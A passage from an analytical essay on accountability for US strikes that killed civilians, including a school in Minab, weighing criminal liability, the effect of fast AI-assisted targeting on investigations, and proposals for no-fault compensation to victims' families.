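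The rule has good reasons behind it. If every fatal error were a crime, soldiers might refuse dangerous but lawful missions or hide their mistakes. But the rule also makes it easy for a whole organisation to avoid blame. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe how an officer who prepares a target can feel that the commander pressed him for a low casualty estimate, while the commander believes that he acted on good information. Each can tell himself that somebody else made the mistake, or that the AI system did if one was used.

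Dereliction of duty was designed for carelessness of this kind, and a force can also impose lesser discipline without proving a war crime. The Pentagon did so after Kunduz but punished nobody after Kabul, which shows how much depends on commanders' willingness to act. In the Minab case, a prosecutor would have to link the outdated entry to a particular person with a duty to correct it. That may be impossible if the analyst reported the change and the computer systems failed to pass it on.

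Secrecy and politics explain the wait over Minab better than speed does. The investigators submitted their report after about two months, about as long as it took to present the first findings on Kunduz. Central Command then kept it for at least seven months. The Pentagon had faced more outside pressure over the earlier strikes in Kunduz and Kabul. MSF could describe the attack on its hospital to the international press, and reporters in Kabul could visit the Ahmadi family. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. Families in Minab feared retribution if they spoke, and the authorities used their dead children for propaganda. The war was also still going on, so an admission could have helped Iran.

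Speed may still have contributed to the mistake. Central Command hit more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, and hurried reviewers are less likely to question an old label. But the United States chose when the war began, and the school had stood there for about ten years. If comparing an old and a new satellite photograph takes ten minutes, checking a thousand fixed targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts for one analyst. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. The campaign would probably have lost little by leaving a doubtful building until the second day.

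A high tempo could also deny accountability by producing more errors than anyone can investigate. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000. If one in 200 led to a credible report of civilian deaths, investigators would have 65 cases from that month alone. The Kunduz inquiry needed three generals and more than a dozen specialists, who interviewed over 65 witnesses and produced some 3,000 pages. No force could conduct 65 inquiries of that size a month. It would investigate the strikes that made headlines and close most of the others after reading its own records. The death of so many children at Minab made a full inquiry almost unavoidable, but a strike that kills one family on a farm is much more likely to go unexamined.

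Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the danger depends more on whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards" than on whether a person or a machine decides. He added that armed forces rarely ask software companies for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. The force that bought Maven to find targets quickly could also buy software that compares every entry on its target list with recent photographs.

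### Payment without proof of fault

Criminal law will usually excuse an honest error, but a state can still pay for the harm. After Kunduz the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It offered the Ahmadi family payments and help leaving Afghanistan. The Pentagon makes such payments as condolences and does not accept that it owes them. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them, but commanders decide whether to pay, and families have no right to the money.

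In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died when the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, again without admitting liability. That was about $249,000 each, more than 40 times the rate in Kunduz. The agreement came almost eight years after the attack, when Iran had a case pending at the International Court of Justice. Compensation for the 157 people identified in Minab would be about $940,000 at the Kunduz rate, or about $39 million at the 1996 rate without allowing for inflation. The larger figure is 13 times what Congress authorised for a year.

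In *War Torts* (2022), which Bo cites, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes a legal duty for states to compensate civilians they harm by accident in lawful attacks, even when no individual committed a crime. She points out that nobody currently owes these victims anything. A 1972 space treaty offers a precedent, making states liable for damage on the ground from satellites they launch, whether or not anyone was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

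Compensation without proof of fault suits fast software because a family in Minab would need to show only that an American missile had hit the school, not whether an analyst, a database or Maven was at fault. If compensation did not depend on blaming officers, they might also speak more freely to investigators, as pilots do after a crash.

Governments have strong reasons to resist a duty to pay compensation. Falling satellites are rare, while a large war can kill thousands of civilians in lawful attacks, and a state defending itself would owe money to people in the country that invaded it. Limiting the duty to autonomous weapons would reduce the bill, but a force could then avoid liability by having an officer press "approve" for every strike, even if she had little time to check. It would be better to cover every strike on a misidentified target, whether a person or a machine chose it.

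Payment could also become a cheap licence to make mistakes. If, as before, one in 200 of the 13,000 strikes is wrongful, and each of those kills five people, the United States would owe about $81 million at the 1996 rate, or some $6,200 for each of the 13,000 strikes. A single Tomahawk missile costs around $2 million, so the expense would hardly make a commander slow down. A much higher rate might, as might taking the money from the responsible command's budget instead of the treasury.

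Money sent through the Iranian government might never reach the families, many of whom belong to the Baluch minority, which that government often represses. A neutral organisation could deliver it if Iran agreed. But the families have had no official explanation of why the missile hit the school. A payment on the American model would not give them one, because it would come without an admission or a published report.
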